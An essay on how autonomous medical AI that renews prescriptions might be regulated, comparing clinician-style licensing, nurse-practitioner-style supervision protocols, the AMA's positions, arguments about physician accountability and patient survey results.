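Eric Bressman and colleagues have proposed licensing AI much as clinicians are licensed. Clinicians must pass examinations and practise under supervision before getting a licence, must renew it, and can lose it. A licence for AI could similarly require repeated tests, fix the scope of its practice, and be revoked if its performance fell. Licensing would also require better evidence than companies sometimes offer. Doctronic told Utah's regulators that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent care cases, which the company had reviewed itself. Urgent care differs from renewing long-term medicines, so an examiner would want to test the AI on renewals before licensing it for them.

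The comparison with a clinician's licence is less convincing for punishment. Physicians who lose their licence lose their livelihood, and the fear of this probably encourages care. Punishment can't deter software, so the penalty has to hurt the company. Licensing each version separately might also allow a company to retire a troubled product and apply again under a new name, unless the licensing body attached the product's record to the company.

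Some physicians oppose independent licences for AI outright. AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), a proposal dated March, called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling such licences for AI "providers". Under the milder text quoted in *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026), the AMA would study how regulators might license autonomous AI and how that would affect the profession.

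The third model is based on how American states regulate nurse practitioners. In some states they practise independently, in others under a collaborative agreement with a physician, and in others under a physician's supervision. Morrell and colleagues would have the FDA assign each autonomous AI to one of these three levels when it reviews the product. Only the lowest-risk products could work without physician oversight.

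For the rest, one or more physicians would sign a written protocol. They would have to work at the practice, specialise in the relevant field and be trained in overseeing the product. The protocol would describe how they supervise the AI and which of its functions are switched on. A regulator could ask to see it, revoke it if problems arose, and bar a physician from signing another. In a prescription renewal service, a family physician might switch on lisinopril but leave blood thinners off until the audits had covered enough patients.

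This arrangement addresses the problem of blaming physicians for what they can't control better than requiring a signature on every order, because the physician who answers for the AI can also turn parts of it off. Morrell and colleagues intend it to supplement device approval. They cite a review that found that independent practice for nurse practitioners improved access to care without lowering its quality, and they predict that autonomous AI would bring similar benefits. That prediction is shaky, because an AI with one approved function may lack a nurse practitioner's wider training. They also assume that a physician will nearly always be available to provide oversight, but physicians are least likely to be available where people most want autonomous AI.

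The Utah pilot already mixes these models, but the state grants the authority by contract, and the drug list is the same for every patient. A local protocol would at least let one physician narrow that list.

### The AMA's two positions

The AMA's October 2026 framework, with its principle that an AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, is compatible with all of this. Under the framework, providers should define the AI's function, examine the evidence and the consequences of failure, set limits on the AI's authority, and revisit the evidence and limits often. According to Kallur, oversight can be "human or institutional". A committee that sets the drug limits, reads the audits and can suspend the chatbot would presumably count as institutional oversight, even if no clinician approved the individual renewals.

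This is hard to reconcile with the policies the AMA's delegates adopted in June. The AMA says those policies treat AI as an assistive tool, not an "autonomous decision-maker", and require physician oversight whenever AI is used in patient care. A chatbot that renews a prescription within a protocol is making a decision in any ordinary sense of the word.

The two positions are compatible only if physician oversight can mean controlling the system as well as approving each case. *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (AMA, 2026) suggests that it can. It keeps clinical judgement and accountability with physicians, but its stated aim is not "to preserve every task physicians perform today". Physicians would help to decide where human oversight remains essential and which work technology can safely support. Under that approach, a physician could write the rules for renewals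 without seeing most of the renewals themselves.

The AMA also has its members' interests to protect. It has campaigned for years against independent practice for nurse practitioners, as the sources cited by Morrell and colleagues show, so its insistence that physicians lead the team is not specific to AI. The October framework is more persuasive because critics outside the profession could also check the evidence it calls for.

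### Can a physician delegate a decision and still own it?

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School make a stronger case for keeping physicians responsible. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, a decision that may have no single correct answer. Many patients differ from those in the trials behind a guideline, so departing from it is often good medicine, and "someone must answer for that deviation". UVA Research News summarises their commentary in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

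Parsons and Rodman hold that to answer for a decision, a clinician has to reason about it and have a stake in the outcome, not just sign a form. They argue that someone who will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently, and that someone who expects to see the patient again also thinks about preserving the relationship.

Having a stake can also distort judgement. Physicians who fear lawsuits sometimes order tests that patients don't need, and a physician afraid of blame might refuse a safe renewal. Still, Parsons and Rodman are right that a patient facing a hard choice deserves a person who takes responsibility for helping with it.

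Their argument may not require a physician to review each routine action. The hard decision about lisinopril came four years ago, when a clinician and the patient weighed high blood pressure against side effects and regular blood tests. Renewing the same dose mostly carries out that decision. If the clinician agreed to automatic renewals for a year, subject to the patient's test results and a list of exclusions, the clinician would have reasoned about the treatment and still have a stake in it. Approving each refill would add little to the clinician's ownership of the decision.

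A physician's sign-off can also fail the standard Parsons and Rodman set. A telehealth physician who approves forty renewals of drugs that other doctors started may not have reasoned about any of them, and doesn't expect to meet the patients. By that standard, this physician owns the decision less than the family doctor who set up the plan.

Their argument requires more of the renewal service when something changes. Once the woman starts taking ibuprofen, renewing her prescription involves a new decision. She might accept a weaker painkiller, or she might accept more frequent blood tests because her knee hurts too much without ibuprofen. An AI could list these options, but a clinician should help her choose, so the service has to detect the change and bring one in.

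Accountability also has to involve the right clinician. A patient's usual doctor can't answer for a prescription renewal without knowing about it, but the remedy is fairly simple. The service could notify the doctor after each renewal and stop renewing before long unless a doctor has agreed to follow the treatment. The second condition would exclude patients without a regular doctor, so the company's own physician would have to take responsibility for their renewals and follow-up.

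### What patients accept

In a November 2026 West Health and Gallup survey of 5,330 American adults, 56 per cent said they would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them (Thompson, 2026, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*). Only 9 per cent would want AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review.

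The survey also asked about particular tasks.

| Arrangement | Comfortable with it for medical images | Comfortable with it for medication |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides, doctor can override | 53% | 49% |
| Doctor decides with help from AI | 52% | 45% |
| No doctor involved | 13% | 11% |

These figures don't establish support for sign-off on every case, because a doctor in the first arrangement can override a decision but may never look at it. An AI that renews prescriptions while physicians read a sample and handle exceptions falls somewhere between the first row and the last. Patients who favor an override may assume that their own doctor sees every order, and might be less comfortable if they knew that a physician they don't know reads one in ten.

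A better survey would describe the actual arrangement, including the waiting time. People might answer differently if they had to choose between a renewal within minutes, with checks on only a sample of renewals, and a renewal the next day with a physician's approval. About half of the respondents were not comfortable with AI deciding on medication even when a doctor could override it, so a clinic that introduces automatic renewals should also offer another way to renew.

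Clinicians underestimated their patients' willingness to accept AI-driven decisions. In a separate survey of 1,007 clinicians, only 36 per cent thought that most of their patients would be comfortable with such decisions. Nearly nine in ten had used AI for work in the past year, but only 20 per cent had any formal training in it. So patients are counting on clinicians to override the AI, though few employers have taught them when to do so.

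Patients also want to know when AI is involved. In a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 American adults, 64 per cent called it extremely or very important that a provider tell them when AI is used for prescription refills, and 81 per cent said the same of medical scans, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *Patients want a say over AI in their care*. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 63 per cent wanted more say over whether AI is used in their care. Doctronic's customers know they have chosen a chatbot, but patients whose clinic hands refills to an AI without telling them might find out only when something goes wrong.
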